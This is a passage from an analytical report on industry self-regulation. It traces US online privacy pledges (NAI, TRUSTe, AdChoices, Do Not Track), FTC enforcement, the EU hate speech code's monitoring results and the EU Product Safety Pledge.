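In July 2000 the FTC praised the principles but still asked for a law. The NAI's members had more than 90 per cent of the market, but a voluntary scheme could not bind the rest, new companies or members who dropped out. Swindle dissented again, fearing that the request would discourage industries from regulating themselves. E-Commerce Times' *FTC Backs Away from Net Privacy Regulation* quotes Norman Mineta, the Commerce Secretary, calling the principles an effective approach "once fully implemented".

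*The Network Advertising Initiative* (Dixon, 2007), a report for the research and campaign group World Privacy Forum, reconstructed the NAI's membership from archived web pages because the NAI kept no public list of former members. The NAI had 12 members in November 2000, five a year later, and two in 2002 and 2003. In 2002 it created a class of associate members who did not have to follow the principles, and by 2005 they outnumbered the full members. An industry expert estimated in 2007 that about ten of at least 50 companies in the business were full members.

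Dixon attributes the decline to the loss of outside pressure after 2000, and the bargaining model predicts such a decline when a threat fades. The timing also counts against Swindle's fear, since companies left after the prospect of a law had receded. But the dot-com crash happened at the same time, and several of the founding companies closed or merged, so membership figures alone can't distinguish companies that abandoned their promises from those that no longer existed. The creation of a membership class without obligations is better evidence of weakening commitment, because the crash doesn't explain it.

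The NAI's membership recovered after the FTC reopened the subject with a workshop in November 2007 and then proposed its own guidelines. The NAI began to revise its principles and considered definitions that would bring in more companies, as ClickZ's *Behavioral Targeting Firms to Reassess Self-Regulation Rules* reported. It had 38 members by its first annual audit, about two years after the workshop, according to Fox Business' *Group: Online ad networks mostly comply with privacy rules*. A later interview in AdExchanger's *Think Do Not Track Is Defined Think Again* puts the number at about 95. Online advertising was growing quickly in those years, so renewed scrutiny was probably not the only cause.

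Even companies that stayed in the NAI and complied gave people fairly little protection. The NAI's opt-out was itself a cookie, so people who cleared their cookies for privacy also deleted the opt-out, and the networks could start tracking them again. The promise also covered only the technology of 2000. By 2007 companies could store identifiers through video players and in other places that clearing cookies didn't reach, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2008), a digital rights group, told the FTC that some were overriding people's choices in this way. Trevor Hughes, who ran the NAI, answered in ClickZ's *States Could Target Behavioral Sector as Industry Battles for Self-Regulation* that the tool was never meant for every kind of tracking. That is a fair description of the agreement, but it also means that a member could keep its promise while the protection shrank.

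Enforcement was no better. The NAI assigned it to TRUSTe, a company that certified websites. In 2002 TRUSTe published the number of complaints it received about NAI members. Later it published only the number it had resolved, and by 2006 it published nothing specific to the NAI. For one year TRUSTe was also an associate member of the NAI, which it was supposed to police.

### Privacy seals and the case against TRUSTe

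TRUSTe was the best known of the seal programmes that the FTC had hoped would provide enforcement. A trade consortium and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, founded it in 1997. Websites could display its badge if they paid a fee and agreed to follow certain practices. The FTC's 2000 survey gave an early sign that the badge guaranteed little. Only about half of the 27 sites in the random sample that had a privacy seal addressed all four principles.

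Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether certified sites deserved more trust than others. A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a different email address into each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each download on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman combined these ratings with TRUSTe's membership list for about half a million popular sites.

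| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones. Companies that seek a seal tend to run elaborate commercial sites, which can fail such tests in more ways, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with forms or downloads. The gap narrowed but remained statistically significant. These results are the clearest case in technology of the adverse selection that Lenox and others found in some trade associations.

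TRUSTe had little incentive to be strict, because rejecting a company meant losing the fee it paid for certification. Edelman counted 3,416 complaints since January 2003, none of which led TRUSTe to require a member to change anything, and found reports of only two revocations in ten years. The share of members with bad sites also seems to have grown, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006. That trend is less certain, because Edelman judged earlier members by their later behaviour.

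TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy. It added that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer in the programme. The first point has some force. TRUSTe's rules did not forbid a site from sending hundreds of emails a week, so a site could fail Edelman's test without breaking any promise to TRUSTe. But people who saw the badge were unlikely to know that. (Edelman also disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.)

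The rival seal, run by the Better Business Bureau, had stricter requirements, including membership of a local bureau. Edelman considers it of positive though limited value, and Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* presented its advantage over uncertified sites as evidence of a strong ethic. With three bad sites in the sample, however, that advantage was not statistically significant, and it disappeared among sites with forms or downloads. The bureau later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few companies had joined.

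In November 2014 the FTC brought its own case against TRUSTe, which had told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013, and that it had let clients go on describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 and agreed not to misrepresent its procedures. Investigators with legal powers had established what outsiders could only infer from complaint reports, but some of the missed checks were by then eight years old. According to the World Privacy Forum, most of the first wave of privacy bodies had disappeared, so they did not last long enough to face such a case.

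### AdChoices and Do Not Track

After the FTC returned to online advertising in 2007, trade associations formed the Digital Advertising Alliance. From 2010 its members marked targeted advertisements with a small blue "AdChoices" icon that linked to an explanation and an opt-out. *AdChoices?*, a 2011 study by Komanduri, Shay and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, checked compliance by reading members' privacy policies, reviewing advertisements on the 100 most popular websites and testing the opt-outs. Most members met some of the requirements, but there were many violations two years after the alliance had published its principles. The most common was an advertisement without the icon or an equivalent label.

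A Carnegie Mellon team that included two of the same researchers also tested whether people could use the opt-out. Its laboratory study of 45 people and nine tools for limiting targeted advertising, including the industry's opt-out pages, found serious usability problems with every tool. A company could therefore comply fully with AdChoices and still leave most people unable to limit targeted advertising as they wanted.

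Do Not Track was meant to be simpler. A person would change one browser setting, and the browser would send every site a signal not to track them. On 23 February 2012 the White House announced that companies delivering nearly 90 per cent of targeted advertisements, including Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL, had agreed to honour such a choice. The alliance expected to put this into effect within nine months.

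The announcement did not specify what companies had to do when they received the signal. Privacy groups thought the signal meant that companies should stop collecting data about a person's browsing. The advertisers had promised to stop using the data to target advertisements, but they planned to keep collecting some of it for market research and other purposes. A working group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, argued about the signal's meaning for years.

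The promise also depended on people choosing the setting themselves. In May 2012 Microsoft said it would turn on Do Not Track by default in the next version of its browser. Advertisers could accept the signal from the few people who would look for the setting, but not from every user of a leading browser. In October the alliance said that its members need not honour Microsoft's default. The alliance left the working group in September 2013, Yahoo stopped responding to the signal in 2014, and the consortium closed the group in 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work. No government body had the power to settle the definition or penalise companies that ignored the signal. The initial coverage looked impressive, like the NAI's 90 per cent, but the companies it counted disagreed about what they had promised.

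### Talks at the Commerce Department

The White House paired its 2012 announcement with a proposed "Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights". While Congress considered it, the Commerce Department would convene companies and consumer groups to write codes of conduct. Adoption would be voluntary, but the FTC could take action against a company that publicly adopted a code and then broke it.

The first talks, on mobile apps, began in July 2012 and took a year. They produced a short notice that would tell users which categories of data an app collected and who it shared them with. Most participants in the talks were willing to test the notice, but few apps used it. The negotiators had agreed on its terms without knowing whether people would understand them. Carnegie Mellon researchers asked 791 people to sort examples of data into the proposed categories and found that people often disagreed about where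 the examples belonged.

Talks on facial recognition began in February 2014. In June 2015 all nine of the consumer and privacy groups still taking part walked out, among them the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. They had asked companies to agree to get permission first in one extreme case, when a company uses facial recognition to identify by name a person on a public street who has never heard of it. No company or trade association in the talks would agree.

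Industry participants argued that a blanket consent rule would restrict harmless or useful applications, and that a flexible code could distinguish between tagging a friend's photograph and following a stranger. The groups replied that they had chosen nearly the most harmful example they could. Since 2008, Illinois had required companies to get consent before collecting face scans, so the proposed code would have given people less protection than an existing state law. The remaining participants finished their recommendations in 2016, which encouraged companies to consider various safeguards but did not require consent.

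The walkout shows a weakness of consensus processes. If nothing happens without agreement, the side that prefers the status quo can wait. Consumer groups could withhold only their endorsement, and they did.

### Punishing a broken promise

Congress gave the FTC power to act against unfair and deceptive business practices long before the web existed. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not need to prove that the company intended to mislead. In 1998 it applied this rule to GeoCities, a host of personal web pages that had allegedly shared members' data contrary to its own statements. It has brought many such cases since.

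The same rule can apply to an industry code, because a company that advertises its membership is making a claim about its conduct. Google told users of Apple's Safari browser that their settings would block its advertising cookies, then placed cookies anyway. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million to settle with the FTC. The complaint also alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with the NAI's code, so a voluntary pledge that the industry had written twelve years earlier contributed to a legal penalty.

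The penalty was possible only because Google was already under an FTC order from an earlier privacy case. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 and in 2019 paid $5 billion for violating it. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the FTC's options further, ruling that the agency could not recover money for consumers through its usual route to court.

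Deception law also holds companies only to what they chose to promise. The FTC told Congress in 2000 that it generally could not require a company to adopt a privacy policy unless its site was for children. A company that promises nothing, or makes only vague promises, therefore faces little risk of enforcement. FTC staff found a lot of vague language in the policies they read that year. One company offered to "do our best to honor your request", and many reserved the right to change their policies at any time. Specific promises are the most useful to the public, but lawyers have good reason to remove them because they create the most legal risk for the company.

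Someone must also discover the breach. Anyone can read a privacy policy, but usually only people inside the company can see what happens to the data. Muris planned to plant false names in companies' lists to see whether the names leaked. This is a cheap and sensible test, but it detects only some kinds of sharing.

### What became law

The children's privacy act of 1998 is still the statute that followed most quickly from these surveys and enforcement cases. It also kept a place for self-regulation, through an arrangement that is co-regulation in the narrow sense. An industry group can submit its own guidelines to the FTC, and companies that follow approved guidelines may be subject to the group's procedures instead of a formal FTC investigation.

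The states acted first to protect adults' privacy. In 2003 California required commercial websites that collected residents' data to post a privacy policy, making the most widely kept voluntary promise a legal duty. A broader law followed in 2018, after Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, gathered enough signatures to put a strict privacy measure to the voters. Legislators passed a somewhat milder bill on the last day he could withdraw his measure. The law gave Californians the right to see and delete their data and to stop companies selling it. The threat behind it was a public vote on a fixed date, which companies could not postpone by making a pledge.

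California also revived the idea behind Do Not Track by requiring companies to treat a newer browser signal, the Global Privacy Control, as a valid request not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state alleged, among other things, that it had ignored the signal. A law passed in 2025 will require browsers to offer such a signal from 2027. The technology is much like Do Not Track in 2012, but the state has defined what the signal means and can punish companies that ignore it.

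About twenty states had general privacy laws by the start of 2026, but Congress had not passed one. A bill cleared a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in 2022 but went no further, and another failed in 2024. The parties disagree about whether a federal law should override stronger state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. Many large companies now ask for a federal law, since a single national standard could replace the separate state laws they must now follow.

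## Test notices: the EU code on illegal hate speech

The European Commission tested what platforms did by having outside groups report posts and record the response, whereas American officials mostly read what websites promised. On 31 May 2016 the Commission and four companies, Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft, presented a three-page code of conduct on illegal hate speech. The companies' main promise was to review the majority of valid reports within 24 hours and remove the posts that were hate speech. The term has a legal meaning here, based on a 2008 EU decision that requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against people because of their race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin.

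Some companies may not have had to change anything to keep the promise. At the launch, Google wrote in *Our commitment to fighting illegal hate speech online* (2016) that it already had efficient systems for reviewing most valid notices in less than 24 hours. In the first test, late that year, the companies together reviewed only 40 per cent of notices within 24 hours, so at least one of them was not yet keeping its promise.

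### How a monitoring exercise works

Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, describes the procedure from interviews and two surveys of the groups that carry it out. For about six weeks, usually once a year, groups that work against racism and other kinds of hatred look for posts that they believe are illegal in their country. A tester reports each post through the form that every user sees, without naming the organisation. If the platform ignores the report, the tester sends it again as a "trusted flagger", a status that platforms give to selected organisations along with a direct line to their moderators. (The DSA later used the same name for organisations that national regulators appoint.)

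The tester records how long the platform took to assess the notice, whether it removed the post, whether it told the tester the outcome, and what kind of hatred the post expressed. The groups send these records to the Commission, which publishes the totals. Twelve organisations took part in 2016, and 36 from 21 countries in 2022. A notice can count as reviewed on time even if the platform decided to leave the post up.

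Michalon points out that the Commission and the companies both have an interest in good results, so much of the figures' credibility comes from the testers. The testers also have interests, since they campaign against hate speech, some have received EU money for monitoring since 2018, and most say the exercises improved their relations with the platforms. They are still sceptical of the results. When Michalon asked them how accurately the Commission's reports represented the platforms' everyday behaviour, the average answer was 2.70 out of 5 in 2019 and 2.74 in 2022.

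### Seven rounds of results

The table combines figures from the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online*, eucrim's *Commission* (2019) and the European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022).

| Test period | Results published | Reviewed within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | December 2016 | 40% |
| Spring 2017 | June 2017 | 51% |
| Late 2017 | January 2018 | 81% |
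| Late 2018 | February 2019 | 89% |
| November–December 2019 | June 2020 | 90% |
| 2021 | October 2021 | 81% |
| March–May 2022 | November 2022 | 64% |

The removal rate followed a similar course. It rose from 28 per cent in the first test to 71 per cent in late 2019, then fell to 62.5 per cent in 2021 and was 63.6 per cent in 2022.

The Commission usually labels the peak "2020", but PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes EU Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* gives the test's end date as 13 December 2019, before the pandemic. The pandemic is therefore one plausible reason for the fall. Another is that companies had begun to expect a law whatever they did. EUbusiness' *Social media platforms improve action against hate speech* (2020) reported that, when the Commission published the peak figures, its vice-president Věra Jourová called the code a success and said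 the time was "ripe" to settle the platforms' responsibilities in legislation. In the bargaining model, companies have less reason to work at a pledge that no longer averts a law. Both explanations apply to the same months, so the Commission's averages cannot distinguish between them. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter cannot explain the fall, because it came five months after the last of these tests.

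Despite the decline, all the companies tested in 2022 still reviewed a majority of notices in time, as they had agreed to do. The Centre for Peace Studies' *Seventh evaluation of the Code of Conduct* gives that year's results by platform.

| Platform, 2022 | Notices | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed | Reporter told the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,558 | 63.8% | 69.1% | 84.9% |
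| Twitter | 1,097 | 54.3% | 45.4% | 57.1% |
| YouTube | 423 | 83.3% | 90.4% | 13.5% |
| Instagram | 398 | 56.9% | 58.4% | 72.6% |
| TikTok | 151 | 91.7% | 60.2% | 74.8% |

Some of these samples are small. Jeuxvideo.com, a French gaming site, received seven notices, and Microsoft, one of the four original signatories, received none. TikTok received 151, which would give its removal rate a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way if the sample were random. It was not, because testers chose what to report. YouTube's removal rate rose from 58.8 to 90.4 per cent in a year, while TikTok's fell from 80.1 to 60.2. Changes in moderation may explain these shifts, but so may changes in the mix of posts, languages and testers.

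### Germany's parallel law

Germany had tried a similar pledge slightly earlier and abandoned it sooner. Its justice ministry formed a task force with Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to get hate speech that was illegal in Germany removed quickly. The government paid jugendschutz.net, a youth protection organisation, to test the companies in three rounds, using a method much like the one the Commission later used. In the last round, in January and February 2017, YouTube deleted 90 per cent of the illegal posts that testers reported as ordinary users, Facebook 39 per cent and Twitter 1 per cent. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, proposed a law within weeks, and parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act that June.

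From January 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act required large networks to remove manifestly illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal content within seven days. They also had to report twice a year on how they handled complaints. Systematic failures, but not single mistakes, could lead to fines of up to €50 million. In 2019 the authorities fined Facebook €2 million because its report had left out many complaints. Critics objected that the law had no penalty for deleting too much. The EU's Digital Services Act replaced most of the law in 2024.

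The German law makes it harder to credit the code with the improvement in the Commission's figures. The largest rise, from 51 to 81 per cent, came between the spring and late 2017 tests, while companies were preparing for German fines. But a high removal rate clearly did not require the threat of a national law. According to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2017), companies removed 80 per cent of the posts that testers reported from Germany in spring 2017, compared with 94.5 per cent from Hungary and 17 per cent from Spain.

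### Tests that companies can see coming

The Commission tells companies roughly when testing will take place, but not the exact dates. Testers told Michalon that platforms can also detect it from the unusual pattern of reports. One said that during testing, "No one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" at the companies' European headquarters. A Commission official conceded that companies were probably aware of the tests but doubted that this changed how they treated hate speech. Rosen (2020) wrote for Facebook in *New EU Report Finds Progress Fighting Hate Speech* that the Commission ran "regular independent tests". The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), which coordinates more than half of the testers, complained that the companies were too closely involved in organising the tests.

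Several groups checked this suspicion by running their own exercises with EU funding. Members of one project, sCAN, collected data in two official and two unofficial exercises between 2018 and 2020. Michalon compared the results and found that platforms usually removed a larger share of posts within 24 hours during the official exercises, sometimes by a wide margin. The main exception was Instagram, where the samples numbered in the tens. In a later "shadow" exercise in 2021, INACH found that companies mostly did worse than in the official one.

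From January 2023, INACH and 21 groups monitored five platforms continuously rather than for six weeks. INACH's *Fact sheet No. 10* reports 19,486 cases, and Michalon concludes from them that most companies fell well short of the code's promise in 2023 and 2024. The fact sheet notes that Facebook and Instagram became more responsive at the same time as an unofficial exercise.

These comparisons are limited because the shadow exercises covered only five countries at a time, and a platform's performance can vary widely between countries. In one project, platforms assessed 98 per cent of reports from Estonia and Slovakia and 2 per cent from Romania. Still, several projects with different members and dates found the same tendency. The official rates are useful, but they probably show what platforms can do when they expect a test, which is better than what they ordinarily do.

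The Commission then cancelled the official exercises of 2023 and 2024 while it negotiated a revised code with the companies, and had INACH run shadow exercises instead. An official told Michalon that the revision was the reason. One campaigner said the Commission had not wanted to put extra pressure on companies during the talks. The official tests stopped for three and a half years, just after the slowest results since 2017. The testers had no part in the negotiations, although the DSA provides for civil society to help draw up such codes.

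### Speed, accuracy and wrongful removal

The code's main promise concerns how quickly platforms review notices, so a platform can meet it and still make the wrong decisions. In its 2025 monitoring, the Slovak group digiQ found that TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess notices from ordinary users, which would count as an excellent result under that promise, but left nearly 80 per cent of the content online. Facebook took a median of 41 days. INACH's *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* also records that platforms removed over 85 per cent of what digiQ reported through channels for expert organisations.

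Removal rates come closer to measuring accuracy, but they are calculated as if the testers were always right. In 2022 Facebook disagreed with the testers on 15.5 per cent of the posts, Instagram on 16.4 per cent and YouTube on 3 per cent. If Facebook was right each time and left all of those posts up, its removal rate of 69 per cent would mean it removed about 82 per cent of the posts that broke the rules.

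Davies (2026) reports in *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes* that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body for disputes under the DSA, overturned 70 per cent of 1,400 decisions to leave reported hate speech online. Users choose which decisions to dispute, so this is not the platforms' general error rate. It does suggest that many of the posts platforms leave up after a complaint are not borderline cases.

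The exercise cannot detect the opposite mistake, the removal of lawful speech. In 2019 the Commission nonetheless saw "no sign of over-removal", according to Fortune (2019), and noted that platforms had removed only 58.5 per cent of posts with racial slurs and degrading images. That figure does not support the conclusion, because testers report only posts they consider illegal, and a platform that deleted everything reported would score 100 per cent. To measure wrongful removal, testers would have to report some lawful posts too and count how many were removed. No official round has done this. Bukovská (2019) examined the code's risks to free expression in *The European Commission's Code of Conduct for Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online*, a paper for a transatlantic working group on online content moderation.

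The companies' best reply is that user reports are a small part of moderation. In the European Commission's *Information provided by the IT companies about measures taken* (2021), Facebook said it had acted on 31.5 million pieces of hate speech between April and June 2021 and had found 97.6 per cent of them before anyone reported them. About 76 per cent of the videos that YouTube removed for hate speech in early 2021 had fewer than ten views. But these figures cover only the content that the companies acted on, and a company could find 97.6 per cent of that content itself while missing most of the hate speech on its platform. Twitter's figures were even harder to interpret, since it penalised 35 per cent fewer accounts for hateful conduct in the first half of 2020, which could mean less hate or less enforcement.

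Facebook also published an outcome measure, estimating that about 5 in every 10,000 content views on the platform included hate speech and that this share had fallen for three quarters in a row. This is closer to what the public wants to know than anything in the Commission's exercises, although Facebook both defined hate speech and did the counting. It also gave a partial figure for mistaken removals. Users appealed against 1.4 million of its hate speech decisions in those three months, and Facebook restored about 88,000 posts, or 6 per cent of those under appeal. The true number of mistakes may be much higher, because most people whose posts Facebook removed did not appeal.

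### Half or two thirds?

On 20 January 2025 the Commission and the board of national regulators recognised a revised version of the code as a DSA code of conduct. Its main commitment is that each signatory will review "the majority (at least 50%)" of notices within 24 hours, according to the European Commission's *Commission Opinion of 20.1.2025 on the assessment of the Code of conduct* (2025). The Commission tests signatories against this figure. Lacourt (2025), in *Revised code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*, also reported a majority, but Euronews (2025) reported at least two thirds. The higher figure comes from the announcement, which EUbusiness reproduced and which referred to "best efforts" to reach two thirds.

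That is the same threshold as in 2016, although companies had averaged 90 per cent in 2019. The new promise covers only notices from "monitoring reporters", the organisations that carry out the tests, while the original covered reports from users in general. A company could therefore keep the new promise by giving priority to a few dozen known groups. Ordinary users now rely on the DSA, which requires platforms to handle everyone's notices in a timely way but sets no 24-hour limit.

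The Commission acknowledges that the 2016 code inspired some of the DSA's obligations. The law requires clear systems for reporting content, priority for trusted flaggers, and replies to people who send notices, all of which the exercises had tested or used. It does not include the code's numerical target. As with other DSA codes, taking part does not in itself prove compliance with the law, and the largest signatories face yearly audits.

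### The 2025 exercise

The first test under the revised code ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) reports that 41 organisations in 24 countries sent 3,356 notices, and that platforms reviewed 57.7 per cent within 24 hours and removed 60.6 per cent of the content. All twelve signatories had agreed to take part, but testers sent relevant notices to only five: Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube.

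The European Commission concluded in *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) that these platforms had kept their promise to review a majority of notices in time. It added that every platform except X considered a significant share of the cases disputed or mistaken, often because testers had used the wrong reporting channel. These disputes can change the figures substantially. TikTok received 362 notices, of which only 241 counted as valid. Counting only those, it reviewed about nine in ten within 24 hours, and removed 67.7 per cent of the content reported through ordinary channels and 83.8 per cent of the content reported through the designated ones.

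INACH published its own results for the same six weeks, based on more than 2,000 cases. Its "trusted partners" are organisations with a special reporting channel.

| Platform, late 2025 | Response within 24 hours | Removed, ordinary users | Removed, trusted partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 72.3% | 60.4% | 35.5% |
| Instagram | 82.2% | 39.2% | 17.4% |
| TikTok | 76.9% | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| X | 55.0% | 53% | 52.6% |
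| YouTube | 19.9% | 26.9% | – |

INACH counted the responses that testers received, which may explain why YouTube's figure of 20 per cent seems to contradict the Commission's conclusion. YouTube gave no sign of having assessed 74 per cent of the notices. It may have reviewed some of them without telling anyone, or they may have gone through the wrong channel. A person who reports a post and receives no response cannot tell whether the notice was reviewed.

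The gap between ordinary users and trusted reporters is also puzzling. In 2022 platforms removed posts flagged by trusted reporters at a rate 25 percentage points higher than those flagged by ordinary users, nearly twice the gap of the year before. In late 2025 Facebook and Instagram removed posts flagged by trusted reporters at a much lower rate than those flagged by ordinary users. Testers normally use the trusted channel after an ordinary report has failed, so it may receive more borderline posts. That could explain the 2025 figures, but the same procedure produced the opposite gap in 2022. INACH says that its members used several channels in 2025, which makes the results harder to compare.

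Whether a post counts as removed has become less clear. Testers found that X often hid a post in one country and left it visible elsewhere, and that Meta often limited a post's visibility instead of deleting it. In Malta, platforms took down none of the Maltese text or video that testers reported, even when testers supplied translations.

The Commission warned that its 2025 results were not comparable with those of earlier rounds because the method had changed so much. Electron Libre still compared them and found a slight decline in removals since 2022. INACH reported a considerable improvement over 2024. But the 2024 exercise was one of the shadow tests that replaced the official round, so part of the improvement may have come from companies knowing that official tests had resumed.

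No company has publicly abandoned this code. X left the disinformation code in 2023, when it was still called Twitter, but it was among the twelve signatories of the hate speech code that the Commission listed in April 2026. Membership requires fairly little of X. According to INACH's figures, it responded to 55 per cent of notices within 24 hours, just above the threshold, and the posts in question are illegal whether or not X belongs to the code.

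## Performance indicators and test purchases: the EU Product Safety Pledge

AliExpress, Amazon, eBay and Rakuten France signed the EU Product Safety Pledge on 25 June 2018. Since then, consumer groups and toy makers have several times bought products from online marketplaces and sent them to laboratories, and their results are much worse than the marketplaces' own figures suggest. Under the hate speech code, testers could only report a post and see what the platform did with it.

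EU law already required marketplaces to remove dangerous listings quickly but, as EUbusiness noted at the launch, it set no deadline. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission and four online platforms sign up to pledge*, talks on the pledge had begun in March 2017. The Commission said it would publish an assessment every six months, which The Register's *Amazon, eBay and pals agree to Europe's other GDPR* (2018) interpreted as holding the threat of legislation over the companies.

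### Two deadlines and ten other promises

The European Commission's *Product Safety Pledge* (2022) gives the pledge's original text with the later signatures. The pledge covers non-food products that third parties sell through a signatory's marketplace. Two of its 12 commitments contain numbers, both of them deadlines. When a national authority notifies a marketplace of a dangerous product, the marketplace must react within two working days to remove the listings identified. When a customer reports a dangerous product, the marketplace must give an "appropriate response" within five working days, but it need not remove the listing.

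The other commitments are looser and apply only as far as is "reasonably and commercially practicable". Signatories agreed to consult Safety Gate (the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products), to act against sellers who repeatedly offer such products, to try to stop removed listings from reappearing, and to inform or train sellers.

The text also says that nobody may use the pledge as evidence in legal proceedings. American regulators had built cases on companies' published privacy promises, and this clause looks like an attempt to prevent similar cases. However, a voluntary document probably could not bind a court.

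### What the indicators measured

Signatories sent their figures to a third party, which combined them before the Commission saw them. The stated reasons were confidentiality and neutral evaluation. Because the figures were combined, the public could not tell how often any one company met its deadlines.

The original pledge had only two indicators. One was the share of identified listings that marketplaces removed within two working days of an authority's notice, and the other was the same share for products they found on recall websites such as Safety Gate. Neither required marketplaces to report a total, and neither covered customers' reports, repeat offenders or listings that reappeared after removal.

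The first progress report appeared in July 2019, 13 months after the launch. According to Petitjean's *First relatively positive assessment of Charter on product safety*, the four companies had taken no more than two working days to remove 87 per cent of the products that authorities reported, and one company had apparently given its sellers no information or training on safety law. The 87 per cent is respectable but not outstanding, because these were the easiest cases, in which an official had already judged the product dangerous and told the marketplace.

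Nine more reports followed, the last in April 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021) called the reporting system "suboptimal" and found that marketplaces had calculated the indicators in different ways, which made it hard to draw conclusions from them. However, it credited the pledge with improving cooperation between marketplaces and authorities.

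A separate official count suggests that removals by marketplaces were a small part of the alert system. The European Commission's *Safety Gate 2021 results* (2022) records that 8 per cent of that year's 2,142 alerts, or about 170, included a note that a signatory or another retail website had removed a listing. Authorities may not have recorded every removal, and one alert can lead to many removals.

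Seven more marketplaces signed between January 2020 and March 2021: Allegro, Cdiscount, Wish, bol.com, eMAG, Joom and Etsy. All eleven signed again when the Commission revised the pledge in 2023, so it lost no members in its first five years. But many marketplaces never joined, which created a free-rider problem because, according to the impact assessment, signatories bore costs that these competitors avoided.

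### Buying the products

In February 2020 BEUC, the umbrella body for European consumer groups, published the results of tests by six of its members. The groups had bought 250 products, including electrical goods, toys and cosmetics, from marketplaces such as Amazon, AliExpress, eBay and Wish. Toy Industries of Europe, a trade association, bought toys in 2020 and again for a report in 2024.

| Tester | Who paid | Products | Result |
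|---|---|---|---|
| Six BEUC members, 2020 | Consumer groups, which live on subscriptions and some public money | 250 products of several kinds | 66% failed EU safety rules |
| Toy Industries of Europe, 2020 | Toy makers | 193 toys from four marketplaces | 97% broke EU rules; about three quarters of those tested for safety were dangerous |
| Toy Industries of Europe, 2024 | Toy makers | Over 100 toys from ten marketplaces | 80% failed EU safety requirements |

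The testers chose the types of product and the listings, so none of these tests used a random sample of what the marketplaces sell. Both organisations also had reasons to publicise bad results. BEUC was campaigning to make marketplaces responsible for what their sellers offer, and the toy makers compete with those sellers. Wish, which supplied some of the products in both 2020 tests, signed the pledge only in July 2020.

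Official inspections give much lower figures. The impact assessment reports that between 2 and 16 per cent of the consumer products that national authorities inspected were dangerous, with a median of 4 per cent. These inspections cover shops as well as websites, and authorities choose what to inspect. The figures also depend on what counts as a failure, since a toy can break EU rules because it lacks a manufacturer's address. The share of all marketplace listings that are dangerous could lie almost anywhere between these figures.

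Unlike the indicators, the test purchases show that buyers using ordinary listings could easily find dangerous goods on marketplaces that had promised to keep them off, more than a year after the pledge began. The purchases don't show whether the pledge reduced the number of such goods, because nobody ran the same test on comparable products before 2018. The toy makers' tests found a lower failure rate in 2024, but this isn't evidence of improvement because they bought from a different set of marketplaces.

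### Meeting the deadline and selling the product

Suppose an inspector buys a phone charger from a marketplace in January. A laboratory finds in March that it can cause electric shocks, and the authority sends a notice in April. The marketplace removes the listing the next day and counts this as a success, although it has offered the charger for at least three months. If another seller lists the same charger under a different name, the indicator excludes that listing until somebody identifies it. Removing a listing also does nothing about the chargers already in people's homes.

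A Danish test of 29 plastic toys from Amazon, eBay and Wish found that nine contained illegal amounts of phthalates, chemicals that make plastic soft. The platforms removed the toys once they knew the results. If an authority had notified them, the removals would have improved the marketplaces' score under the pledge.

Authorities can inspect only a tiny share of what is on sale, and sellers replace the products that authorities find. Alleweldt, Kara and colleagues (2021) reported in *Study to support the preparation of an evaluation of the General Product Safety Directive* that authorities often lacked staff and money and that recalled products kept reappearing on marketplaces. If the manufacturer was outside the EU, the marketplace was often the only company an authority could reach, but the law at the time did not treat it as a distributor with duties of its own.

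The companies blamed the notices. ECIPE, a Brussels think tank, examined 918 official alerts in a study that Amazon and Rakuten funded (ECIPE 2020), and found that many lacked the details a marketplace would need to remove a product quickly. The funding is a reason for caution, but the Commission's figures support the complaint. In 2018 and 2019, 12.8 per cent of alerts about products sold online lacked all four basic identifiers (manufacturer, brand, model, and batch number or barcode), compared with 0.5 per cent for products sold in shops. Better notices would help marketplaces find more listings, but not listings for products that no authority has tested.

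### Pledge+ and the General Product Safety Regulation

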